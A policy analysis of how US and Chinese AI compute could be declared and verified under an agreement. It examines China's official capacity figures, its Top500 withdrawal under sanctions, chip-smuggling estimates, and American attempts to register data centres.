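China's official total rose from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025. The growth rate that 周 and 赵 report for September 2026 implies a total of about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so capacity rose by about 266 EFLOPS in the third quarter and 536 in the fourth. It rose by no more than about 410 EFLOPS in any of the next three quarters.

A change of agency can't explain this, since MIIT announced both the June and December totals. In August, the head of the NDA also gave nearly the same June figure, 780,000 PFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). A new number format is also an unlikely explanation if Tao's label for the June figure is right.

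China certainly built a lot of computing capacity in 2025. Local figures show that Guizhou, a poor south-western province with many data centres, nearly tripled its computing power to more than 150 EFLOPS, according to China Daily (2026). Beijing's rose from about 22 to 60 EFLOPS, according to the city government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). IDC and Inspur also raised their estimate of the national total for 2025. In February of that year they forecast 1,037 EFLOPS, but their later report, covered in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, implies a total of about 1,371 EFLOPS, which is still 14% below the official figure.

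Chinese data centres had room for the extra machines. The number of standard racks rose from 10.85 million in June to 13.73 million in December. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the added racks could supply 7.2 gigawatts. The extra 802 EFLOPS would need about 1.1 gigawatts if it came from H100s, or several times that if it came from less efficient chips. But the rack figures give some reason to suspect a wider definition. The June count covered racks in "computing centres", while the December count covered "computing facilities". The number of racks rose by about 0.4 million in the second quarter of 2025, then by an average of 1.4 million in each of the next two quarters.

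Chips are harder to account for than racks. The official increase equals about 810,000 H100s. Even on the generous assumption that half the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count and every chip smuggled in during 2025 went into service in those six months, they would add up to only about 764,000 H100-equivalents. Legal imports probably couldn't have added much because, by ChinaTalk's account, H20 sales ended in April, although some buyers may have installed their chips months after delivery. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, raised its capital spending by only 3% in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips, according to China Securities Journal (2026). The high ends of ChinaTalk's ranges would cover the shortfall, so construction alone could still explain the official increase.

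Some of the increase could also be late counting, in which officials add machines that had been running for months. The NDA's own platform was catching up. According to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, it could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS at the end of December, or about 54% of the national total. By the end of March it could monitor 1.37 million. The platform gained more than 500,000 PFLOPS while the national total rose by less than 300,000, which means that many of the machines it added must already have existed. This doesn't prove that the national total was also delayed, because it already included most of the unmonitored capacity.

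The evidence best fits a mixture of new construction and late or wider counting, but it is not conclusive, and the proportions are unknown. To work them out, American negotiators would need Beijing to publish the definition it used for each date and the numbers of facilities added by construction and by registration.

Growth in 2026 will be a stricter test of the official total. Between December and September, the total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS, or 1.0 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the combined compute of all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. To add that much, China would have had to greatly increase its chip production or import many fast chips such as Nvidia's H200. When ChinaTalk published its estimate, regulators had not yet cleared Chinese orders for the H200.

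### "6,000 times" the known total

In April 2026, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a story from the South China Morning Post, compared MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's machines on the Top500 supercomputer ranking. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that the listed Chinese machines have a combined speed of about 0.3 EFLOPS.

The two figures measure different things. To enter the Top500, the owner of a supercomputer runs a standard problem on it in 64-bit arithmetic and submits the result. Submission is voluntary, and Chinese institutions had stopped entering their best supercomputers. MIIT's total is the sum of manufacturers' FP16 ratings for AI machines across China, most of which nobody would enter in the Top500.

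The Star's article acknowledges that China's official total and the supercomputer ranking are not directly comparable, and puts the official total at 120 to 230 EFLOPS in the ranking's 64-bit format. That estimate may still be too high, because it assumes that AI chips are 8 to 16 times faster in FP16 than in 64-bit arithmetic, and the ratio for the H20 is well over 100. Most of the gap that remains after any such conversion comes from comparing a country's data centres with a short list of supercomputers.

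The same arithmetic would also produce an American "dark pool". Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents come to about 5,000 EFLOPS at FP16, while El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the ranking, has about 1.8 EFLOPS. By this method, Google alone would have more than 2,700 times El Capitan's computing power, although Google's data centres are not secret.

### Idle centres and local ambitions

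Some of the capacity in the Chinese total is little used. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an analysis in the Australian publication The Strategist, reports that some data centres in western China use only 20 to 30% of their capacity, against a government goal of over 60%. Many are far from customers and lack fast enough connections to the east. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) gives a more cautious assessment, but it finds wide differences in how heavily AI centres are used and identifies those built by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular as needing to deliver more.

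MIIT's figure for rack utilisation in mid-2026, 71.4%, looks much better than the reports of idle centres would suggest. But rack utilisation normally means the share of racks with equipment in them, and a full rack may hold idle chips. The official average and the reports could therefore both be accurate.

Tencent's shortage doesn't contradict those reports either. Tang Daosheng, a senior executive, told China Securities Journal that the company had never had quite enough compute. Tencent wants fast chips in large, well-connected clusters, so a few hundred slower ones in a remote province are of little use to it. By MIIT's count, 52 facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026. A foreign government would probably care most about these facilities, but the published figure doesn't include their names or locations.

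A declaration should still count idle chips, because their owner could use them later and an agreement that ignored them would give each side an incentive to call its reserves idle. Idle centres do show that local officials had reasons beyond customers' demand for computing to build them and announce them.

The Strategist describes western provinces competing for data centres with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Shaanxi, which the national plan had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for users, according to 廉 (2026). Xi has rebuked local leaders, asking whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.

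An official who has promised a certain number of PFLOPS can meet the promise on paper by counting planned machines, choosing the higher of two rated speeds or reclassifying an old data centre. This shows a motive and an opportunity to overstate capacity, but does not show that any official has done so.

### Lessons from Chinese output statistics

Economists have argued for decades about whether Chinese officials inflate gross domestic product (GDP) figures, and their work gives some idea of how large such distortions can be. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported growth with their electricity use, which attracts less political attention. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, as one would expect if officials inflated their numbers when promotions were at stake.

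*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen, Xilu Chen and colleagues, found that the national statistics bureau knew about local exaggeration and corrected for it, cutting the provinces' combined output by about 5% of GDP. After 2008, the bureau did not increase its correction as the exaggeration grew. Using tax records, which are harder to inflate because companies pay tax on what they report, the paper estimated that growth between 2010 and 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate.

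Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used satellite measurements of light at night to weigh economic indicators, and argued in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017) that the official GDP growth rate could be too low. Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu inferred living standards from household spending on food, and found in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Statistics Too Smooth?* (2016) that official data understated growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s. In *The Quality of China's GDP Statistics* (2014), Carsten Holz found few suspicious patterns in the digits of the official data and judged the evidence of falsification unconvincing. But he added that the statistics bureau had ample scope to falsify data in ways outsiders could hardly detect.

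If China's compute figures have the same flaws as its GDP figures, the most likely problem is that local numbers are exaggerated and the central government only partly corrects them. The national total would then be somewhat too high, but not fabricated. The compute figures may be less reliable than GDP, though, because the statistics bureau has spent decades learning where provinces exaggerate, while the national compute series in its present form goes back only to 2025.

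Researchers could apply one of the GDP tests to compute by adding up the provincial totals and comparing the sum with the national total. Guizhou, Beijing and Jiangsu together reported about 260 EFLOPS of AI capacity for the end of 2025, a sixth of the national figure. Jiangsu's figure appears in the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Completing the sum would require totals from the other 28 provinces, all for the same date and in the same number format.

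## Sanctions and the disappearance of Chinese machines from public view

Outsiders have the most trouble counting China's chips when the owners want to hide them. Chinese institutions used to publish details of their best supercomputers, but stopped after the United States began cutting off the owners and makers of such machines from American technology. Supercomputers are only a small part of the compute that an AI agreement would cover, but this history gives some idea of how China responds when disclosure seems to lead to sanctions.

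### China on the Top500

The Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, has been published twice a year since 1993. The Chinese machines Tianhe-1A, Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight each held first place at some point between 2010 and 2017. Tianhe-2, developed by China's National University of Defence Technology, led from 2013 to 2015, and TaihuLight led in 2016 and 2017, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the list, recalled that Chinese institutions had treated a place in the top ten as a trophy, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. By November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 machines and the United States had 117, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025),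 a Swedish trade-press article that is very critical of the list.

The American restrictions started in 2015, when Washington blocked technology exports to four facilities linked to Tianhe-2, according to Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), and Intel could no longer sell the chips for the machine's upgrade. In June 2019 the Commerce Department added five more organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. One was Sugon, a server maker with 63 systems on the Top500 list at the time, according to HPCwire (2019). *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, links the decision to the military uses of exascale computers, which reach at least 1 EFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic.

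The U.S. Department of Commerce added seven more organisations to its Entity List in April 2021. *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) names chip companies such as Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics, and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen and Wuxi. According to Janes, the department accused the seven of being involved in building supercomputers for China's armed forces or weapons programmes.

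In 2022 a Chinese scientist anonymously told the South China Morning Post that the country's supercomputing institutions had indefinitely stopped submitting data. The newspaper reported that China had by then completed prototypes of three exascale machines. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the stop to 2023. The accounts may differ because Chinese institutions held back their best machines first and the ordinary ones later.

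Foreign experts knew about the exascale machines anyway. Dongarra said in 2023, after a visit to Beijing, that all three might already be running. He explained that specialists had a general idea of the machines' design from papers on research done with them (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). Elektroniktidningen puts two of them, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, at about 1.3 EFLOPS each. It says OceanLight's operators reported its speed to a prize competition in 2021, a year before an American machine became the first on the Top500 to pass 1 EFLOPS.

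OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also seem to have been missing from China's domestic ranking. In November 2026 a new computer, LineShine, led that ranking with 4.5 times the performance of the 2025 leader, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). LineShine's speed is 2.198 EFLOPS, so the 2025 leader reached about 0.49 EFLOPS, far below the 1.3 attributed to those two machines.

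LineShine also leads the Top500. It entered the list in June 2026 and was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big system from China had been reported. China had 40 machines on the list in November 2025. A year later it had 18, which put it in seventh place, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

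### Why the submissions stopped

Dongarra has repeatedly given fear of sanctions as the reason, but he was guessing at Beijing's thinking. Ling reported in 2023 that Dongarra speculated a Chinese machine in first place might lead Washington to restrict technology further. According to Asia Financial, he told The Wall Street Journal a year later that China had faster computers than the top American machines but was not submitting results for fear of tougher measures.

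The anonymous scientist from 2022, who comes closest to being an inside witness, blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. China's science ministry, which supervises supercomputing research, did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

James Lin, vice director of the supercomputing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made the same connection publicly in June 2026. At a conference in Hamburg, he showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the Top500 with institutions on the Entity List. In *ISC'26 recap*, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood (2026) took the slide to mean that Washington had used the ranking to choose which institutions to restrict. The match doesn't prove that, because American officials gave military reasons for the listings and would have wanted to restrict China's largest computing centres even if those centres had never entered a ranking.

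The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. After the 2015 restrictions, China kept submitting machines, took first place again in 2016, and had far more entries than any other country in 2019. The 2015 restrictions hit computing centres, while the 2019 and 2021 listings also hit companies that designed China's own processors. One possible explanation is that officials tolerated losing some American chips but not the risk to the companies meant to supply replacements. No Chinese official has confirmed this.

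Some Chinese machines may be missing because China couldn't get the hardware to build them. DIGITIMES attributes the decline in systems from Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, to its addition to the Entity List in March 2023, and also points to the wider controls on advanced chips. Lost access to hardware could explain why China submitted fewer ordinary machines, but it can't explain the absence of exascale machines that were already running.

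American companies rarely submit their AI systems to the Top500 either. Andrew Rohl, who directs Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, said that xAI, Google and top defence facilities kept powerful systems off the list for reasons of sensitivity or economics (Liu, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*). An owner's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it fears sanctions. The evidence is stronger for the Chinese institutions because they had competed eagerly and then withdrew as sanctions listings grew. Sanctions are probably the main reason they withheld their best machines, though the evidence is circumstantial.

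### What LineShine's designers kept back

LineShine seems to be an exception to a policy that is still in force. Dongarra, who inspected the machine in Shenzhen, was told that its designers felt free to submit it because it had been built without government money. Lockwood heard that they still had to fight Chinese officials for permission. The Shenzhen centre also risked less than most by submitting, because it had been on the Entity List since 2021.

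LineShine's designers published its measured speed, number of processor cores and power use of about 42 megawatts. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes its memory, network and software over several pages, but notes that the processor's exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process are "not stated". The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* says the manufacturer and process are what Washington would most want to know.

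Outsiders have tried to work out who designed and made the processor. Lockwood found Huawei's mathematical library in the machine's software. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* reports that Jon Peddie Research attributed the processor to Huawei, and names the Chinese foundry SMIC as the likely manufacturer by elimination. Nobody has confirmed either company's role. The machine's size is also slightly uncertain. The benchmark ran on 22,680 nodes, the separate computers that make up the system, but Lockwood infers from a network diagram that there are 23,552. The other 872 nodes would together have a rated FP16 speed equal to that of about 425 H100s.

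LineShine as a whole is rated at about 11 EFLOPS in FP16, equal to about 11,000 H100s or 0.4% of China's official AI capacity. American negotiators would learn little about that capacity from the machine, but its reception gives Beijing a reason for caution. On the day LineShine took first place, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation called for stronger controls on the export and manufacture of ordinary processors for China, according to Clark's *China takes supercomputer crown from US for first time since 2017*. LineShine uses no graphics processors, the chips American controls have focused on, and Goodrich called this a loophole.

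### From disclosure to sanction

A detailed public description of a computer can help a foreign government trace the machine's supply chain. The processor's name points to its designer, and other records or a physical examination may identify the foundry. The government can then restrict the designer, the foundry or their suppliers, which does more damage than blacklisting a single computing centre.

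Sugon's case shows that published details of a supercomputer can identify companies that are later sanctioned. HPCwire describes a Sugon machine, 43rd on the June 2019 Top500 list, with more than 5,000 processors from Hygon, a company that made chips based on designs from the American firm AMD. The Commerce Department sanctioned Sugon, Hygon and two related chip companies that month. American officials could just as well have learned about Hygon from AMD as from the Top500 entry. The department later sanctioned firms that had given Sugon manufacturing support, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce sanctions Chinese firms*.

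A compute declaration would make this work much easier because it would list owners and chip types for hundreds of sites at once. The threat is current. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies". Two weeks later Beijing announced export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). An American declaration that named suppliers could also help Beijing choose targets. China objects more broadly that transparency favours the stronger side, but fear of sanctions would be a reason to withhold suppliers' names even if the two sides were equal.

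Declaring smuggled chips could provide evidence of an offence. If Beijing declared 5,000 Nvidia B200s at a site, it would be admitting that China had obtained chips the United States doesn't allow it to buy. If the declaration included serial numbers, investigators could use Nvidia's records to trace the chips to the first buyer and from there to the reseller.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which Epoch AI says would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. This implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, somewhat above Beijing's official figure for the same date.

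Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so such estimates rely on known cases and assumptions about the rest. ChinaTalk's median estimate is lower, at about 450,000. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a figure of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and treated each chip as roughly equal to an H100, reasoning that smugglers choose the best chips available. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 accounted for a Financial Times report of at least $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips in a single quarter, and for the arrival of the B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

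The CNAS range for 2024 alone ran from 17,500 to 780,000 chips. Epoch AI's range for the whole period is proportionally narrower, but its high end is still more than five times its low end. The two ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about four-fifths of what China officially had at the end of 2025. An American inspector who relied on the median could easily accuse Beijing of hiding nonexistent chips or overlook several hundred thousand real ones.

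Customs records provide a partial check. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of chips smuggled by this route. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause. For example, servers made in Malaysia may have gone through a third country, and the two customs services may have recorded the trade differently. The totals also don't show how many of the servers held restricted chips.

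The revealing figures in the comparison came from China's customs service, which presumably didn't publish them to document smuggling. If officials there conclude that the figures help American enforcement, they could stop publishing them in such detail, as the supercomputing centres did with their benchmark results.

### What Chinese companies still publish

Chinese secrecy about compute is selective, and companies disclose a lot when they need customers, investors or prestige. Huawei published a roadmap for its AI chips in September 2025, while already under American sanctions. Epoch AI used Huawei's plans to estimate that the company would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A roadmap attracts customers and signals that sanctions have failed, but it describes future chips and doesn't list who owns the existing ones.

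Smaller chip makers have to tell investors what they sell. ChinaTalk drew on company reports for many of its estimates, such as about 53,000 chips from Iluvatar by mid-2025, 25,000 from Moore Threads and 80,000 from Enflame. It expected the prospectuses of companies preparing to go public to give a clearer picture of shipments and revenue. Sanctions are one of several risks these firms face, and they may gain more from a stock market listing than from keeping their sales secret.

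Officials announce large clusters too. In April 2026 the operators of a site in Zhengzhou, in central China, expanded it from 30,000 to 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). The article gives the city, the dates and the number of chips but not their maker, which greatly affects the cluster's capacity. If the chips perform like Huawei's 910C, 60,000 of them equal about 46,000 H100s by ChinaTalk's conversion. If they are closer to those of Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, they equal fewer than 8,000.

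Most of these disclosures come from organisations with something to gain from them. Owners of smuggled chips have no comparable reason to publicise their hardware, so a declaration would need to offer those owners some protection. The operators of LineShine and the Zhengzhou cluster both left out the chip maker's name, so Beijing might be willing to declare sites and even quantities before suppliers.

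### Three ways to protect what China declares

Washington could offer an amnesty, promising not to act against the holders of any chips that Beijing declared by an agreed date, however the chips had reached China. This would let China keep perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents that had got past US export controls, and would weaken the deterrent against further evasion. A future cut-off date would also give buyers a reason to smuggle in as many chips as they could before then.

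A cut-off date in the past would avoid this rush, but inspectors would need to know when each chip had arrived. They could sometimes tell from the model. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips, which include the B200, at the very end of 2024, so a B200 can't have reached China in 2023. For older models, inspectors would have to rely on purchase papers, which smugglers may have forged.

The two governments would also have to decide whether the amnesty covered the sellers, many of whom are outside China and easier for American prosecutors to reach than the buyers. If it did, Washington might have to drop cases like the alleged $2.6 billion plot that ChinaTalk used in its estimate. If it didn't, Chinese buyers would be handing over evidence against their suppliers.

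*A ban on using declarations for sanctions.* Washington could instead promise never to blacklist anyone based on China's declarations. It would then be unable to act on the best list of Chinese suppliers it had ever had, even if the list revealed a company working for the Chinese military. It would presumably insist on remaining free to act on independent evidence, but Beijing could not then tell whether a new listing came from American intelligence or from its own declaration. Before the exchange, the United States could give a neutral third party a sealed record of what it already knew, but it would be reluctant to trust anyone with such a file.

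A ban limited to named companies would also leave a large gap. In response to LineShine, Goodrich proposed tighter rules for a whole class of processor, which could hurt the machine's suppliers even if nobody knew who they were. To close this gap, Washington would have to freeze part of its export policy, which it has repeatedly tightened.

American procedure gives Beijing another reason to doubt the promise. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which maintains the Entity List, says that a committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously. If the United States broke the agreement by listing a company, a single department could block its removal unless the president intervened. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, so a promise from the Commerce Department alone would not be enough.

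Under aggregate reporting, China could declare the computing capacity at each site without naming the chip makers or suppliers. This is the easiest of the three options for Washington to offer, since it could leave its sanctions policy unchanged, and it fits what Chinese organisations already publish. But the declaration would be harder to verify, because without chip models American analysts could not compare it with manufacturers' production and sales records, which are the best way to find out whether any chips are missing.

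A benchmark could replace some of the lost detail. LineShine's operators proved its speed by running a standard problem for four and a half hours, without revealing who made the processor. Inspectors could ask for a similar test at a declared AI site. But a country under a compute ceiling, unlike an owner entering the Top500, would want a low score and could run the test slowly or leave some chips disconnected. Inspectors would have to compare the site's power use during the test with its use in the preceding months, and investigate if the site normally drew much more.

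## American attempts to register private compute

If China handed over a list of its data centres, it would expect a comparable one in return, which the US government doesn't have. Since 2023 federal officials have tried to make companies report large clusters, identify their foreign cloud customers and say how much electricity their data centres use, but none of these efforts has produced a register. An American declaration would have to start with either new reports from companies or private researchers' estimates.

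### The order of 2023 and the reporting rule

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that came close to creating a compute register. It directed the Commerce Department to require any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. Developers of the most capable AI models had to report separately on training, security and safety tests.

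Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence, so he didn't need a new law. As the department explained in the Federal Register (2024), the Act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also expressly covers studies of American industry's capabilities. The department argued that military suppliers would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know which companies had the hardware to build them.

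The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, companies can ignore a federal questionnaire that lacks approval. BIS already had standing approval for industry surveys, which probably saved it a lot of time. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning advanced models, so it may have missed those that owned large clusters and only rented them out.

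In September 2024 BIS proposed regular reporting to follow up the survey:

1. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it planned within six months to acquire a large cluster or to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
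4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

A cluster counted as large if its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second when training AI. The order's interim threshold had used the same computing speed but a slower link, 100 gigabits a second, and had applied only to machines in a single data centre.

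BIS excluded the sparse speeds that can double a chip's rating, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. This made its definition more precise than the one in Xiamen's manual, but it didn't name a number format, so a company would have reached the threshold with about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or about 100,000 at FP16.

Even the lower figure is very high. Zhengzhou's cluster of 60,000 Chinese chips would fall just short of it on the most generous estimate of their speed, while Shanghai's registration threshold was equal to only about 180 H100s. BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024. A company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have had no cluster to report. Unless BIS raised the threshold, more sites would reach it as chips got faster. A cluster of 20,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough.

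The proposal had two other weaknesses as the basis for a declaration. It applied to companies "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so an owner might not have had to report one it already had. And the topics BIS committed to asking about concerned AI models and risks to national security. They didn't include a cluster's location or computing power, which the order required companies to report, although BIS was free to add questions.

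President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect these reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a president could order a new survey as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act.

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

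In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have had to report foreign customers who used their chips to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied only partly on Biden's order. It also relied on emergency economic powers and an order Trump signed at the end of his first term. It too seems never to have become a final rule.

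This rule would have produced only a small part of a register. Cloud companies would have kept most of the customer records themselves and certified each year that they were checking identities. They would not have had to report a Chinese company that rented chips to run an existing model, because the reporting duty applied only to training. The proposal also left out American customers, who presumably rent most of the capacity.

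### A survey of energy, not chips

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department, is closer than anyone else in the federal government to having a list of American data centres. It identified 196 companies that operated data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, then launched three pilot studies in March 2026 that asked each company about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The agency had reason to start cautiously, because it had halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

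Companies could ignore the pilots because the agency ran them under a type of clearance that allows only voluntary surveys. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026). The pilot questions covered electricity consumption, on-site generation, cooling, floor area, year of construction and "server metrics". The server metrics might reveal how many servers a site has, but the letter does not mention chip models, customers or workloads.

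The agency has now proposed the national survey but not yet run it. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), a trade-press report, describes a 27 November notice proposing a new annual questionnaire, Form EIA-872. It would cover every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, enough to power perhaps 1,000 H100s, and EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the definition of a data centre includes campuses that share power and cooling, as well as separate areas within larger buildings.

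The notice doesn't say whether companies would have to answer, despite the April promise. EIA probably has the power to make them. Senators Warren and Josh Hawley told the agency in a March letter, published by Warren's office, that a 1974 law lets the agency demand data from facilities that use a lot of energy. The notice doesn't list the questions, but it describes the subject as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". EIA expects each response to take under nine hours. BIS had expected its quarterly reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most about 15 companies, or more than 300 hours each.

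EIA would publish only totals, under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts companies' answers to statistical uses. As under China's Statistics Law, the government would need the companies' consent or new legislation to give another country the figures for individual sites. The national total might still give Chinese negotiators a rough upper limit on American compute, though a loose one, because ordinary servers with no AI chips use electricity too.

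### Bills, grid registers and a test in Texas

*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, urges Congress to make EIA collect more detail on electricity use. Data centres would have to report separate figures for computing equipment and cooling, and for training AI models and running them. This would give the government its first official measure of how companies use their chips, though still in units of electricity.

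The bills now in Congress would mostly collect environmental data. H.R. 9183, introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late, and would publish the reports with confidential business information removed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill went to two committees, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, the next day. A 2024 bill on the same subject proposed only voluntary reports.

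Another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would direct EIA to measure data centres' electricity use. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* said in November that the Senate was considering it. 商傳媒 reported that Congress passed it on 1 December, but this may refer to a vote in only one chamber.

Bills that haven't become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, reports that Representative Greg Landsman plans a combined bill that would require disclosure of water use and ban secrecy agreements between developers and public officials. Outside researchers rely heavily on local records, so the ban could help them more than some of the reporting bills would.

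Grid regulators may get a list of large sites sooner. According to 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a large-load register in which utilities, including those on the PJM grid that serves much of the eastern United States, must list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. The utilities would supply the data, so officials could use it to check data centre owners' own statements.

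| Measure | Threshold | Roughly equal to, in H100s | Subject of the reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 10^20 operations a second per cluster | 50,000 to 100,000 | Clusters, AI models and security | Order revoked; no final rule known |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of computing equipment | 1,000 | Energy and site characteristics | Open for comment |
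| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | More than 50 MW | 35,000 | Environmental impacts | Pending |
| Large-load register | 50 MW | 35,000 | Large electricity customers | Approved, according to 商傳媒 |

Recent surveys in Texas give some idea of how companies would respond. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reported in June that fewer than a third of companies had answered a state agency. A later audit, ordered by Governor Greg Abbott, had more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

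The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had promised to keep individual answers confidential. It asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish theirs, but by 3 December the developers of only six projects had indicated that they were open to it. An ERCOT executive thought worries about revealing exact locations might be part of the reason, and ERCOT agreed to ask for the county instead of GPS coordinates.

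The governor's backing probably helped, although the two surveys also differed in other ways. The companies were reluctant to publish their answers, and they would probably also object to a declaration, which would pass those answers to a rival state. Their objection to giving locations is weaker for the largest sites, which anyone can find in satellite images.

### What outsiders can see without a register

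*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on detecting violations of AI agreements, uses Epoch AI's data to show how much AI compute can be traced from public information. Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to named companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, counted as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres held only 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

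The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts about 2.75 million H20s and Huawei chips alone, so China can't have had only 1.12 million physical chips. The 1.12 million figure matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's share, measured in H100-equivalents. The catalogued sites therefore held about 3 million H100-equivalents, and a negotiator who expected to find that many physical chips on a visit could be badly wrong.

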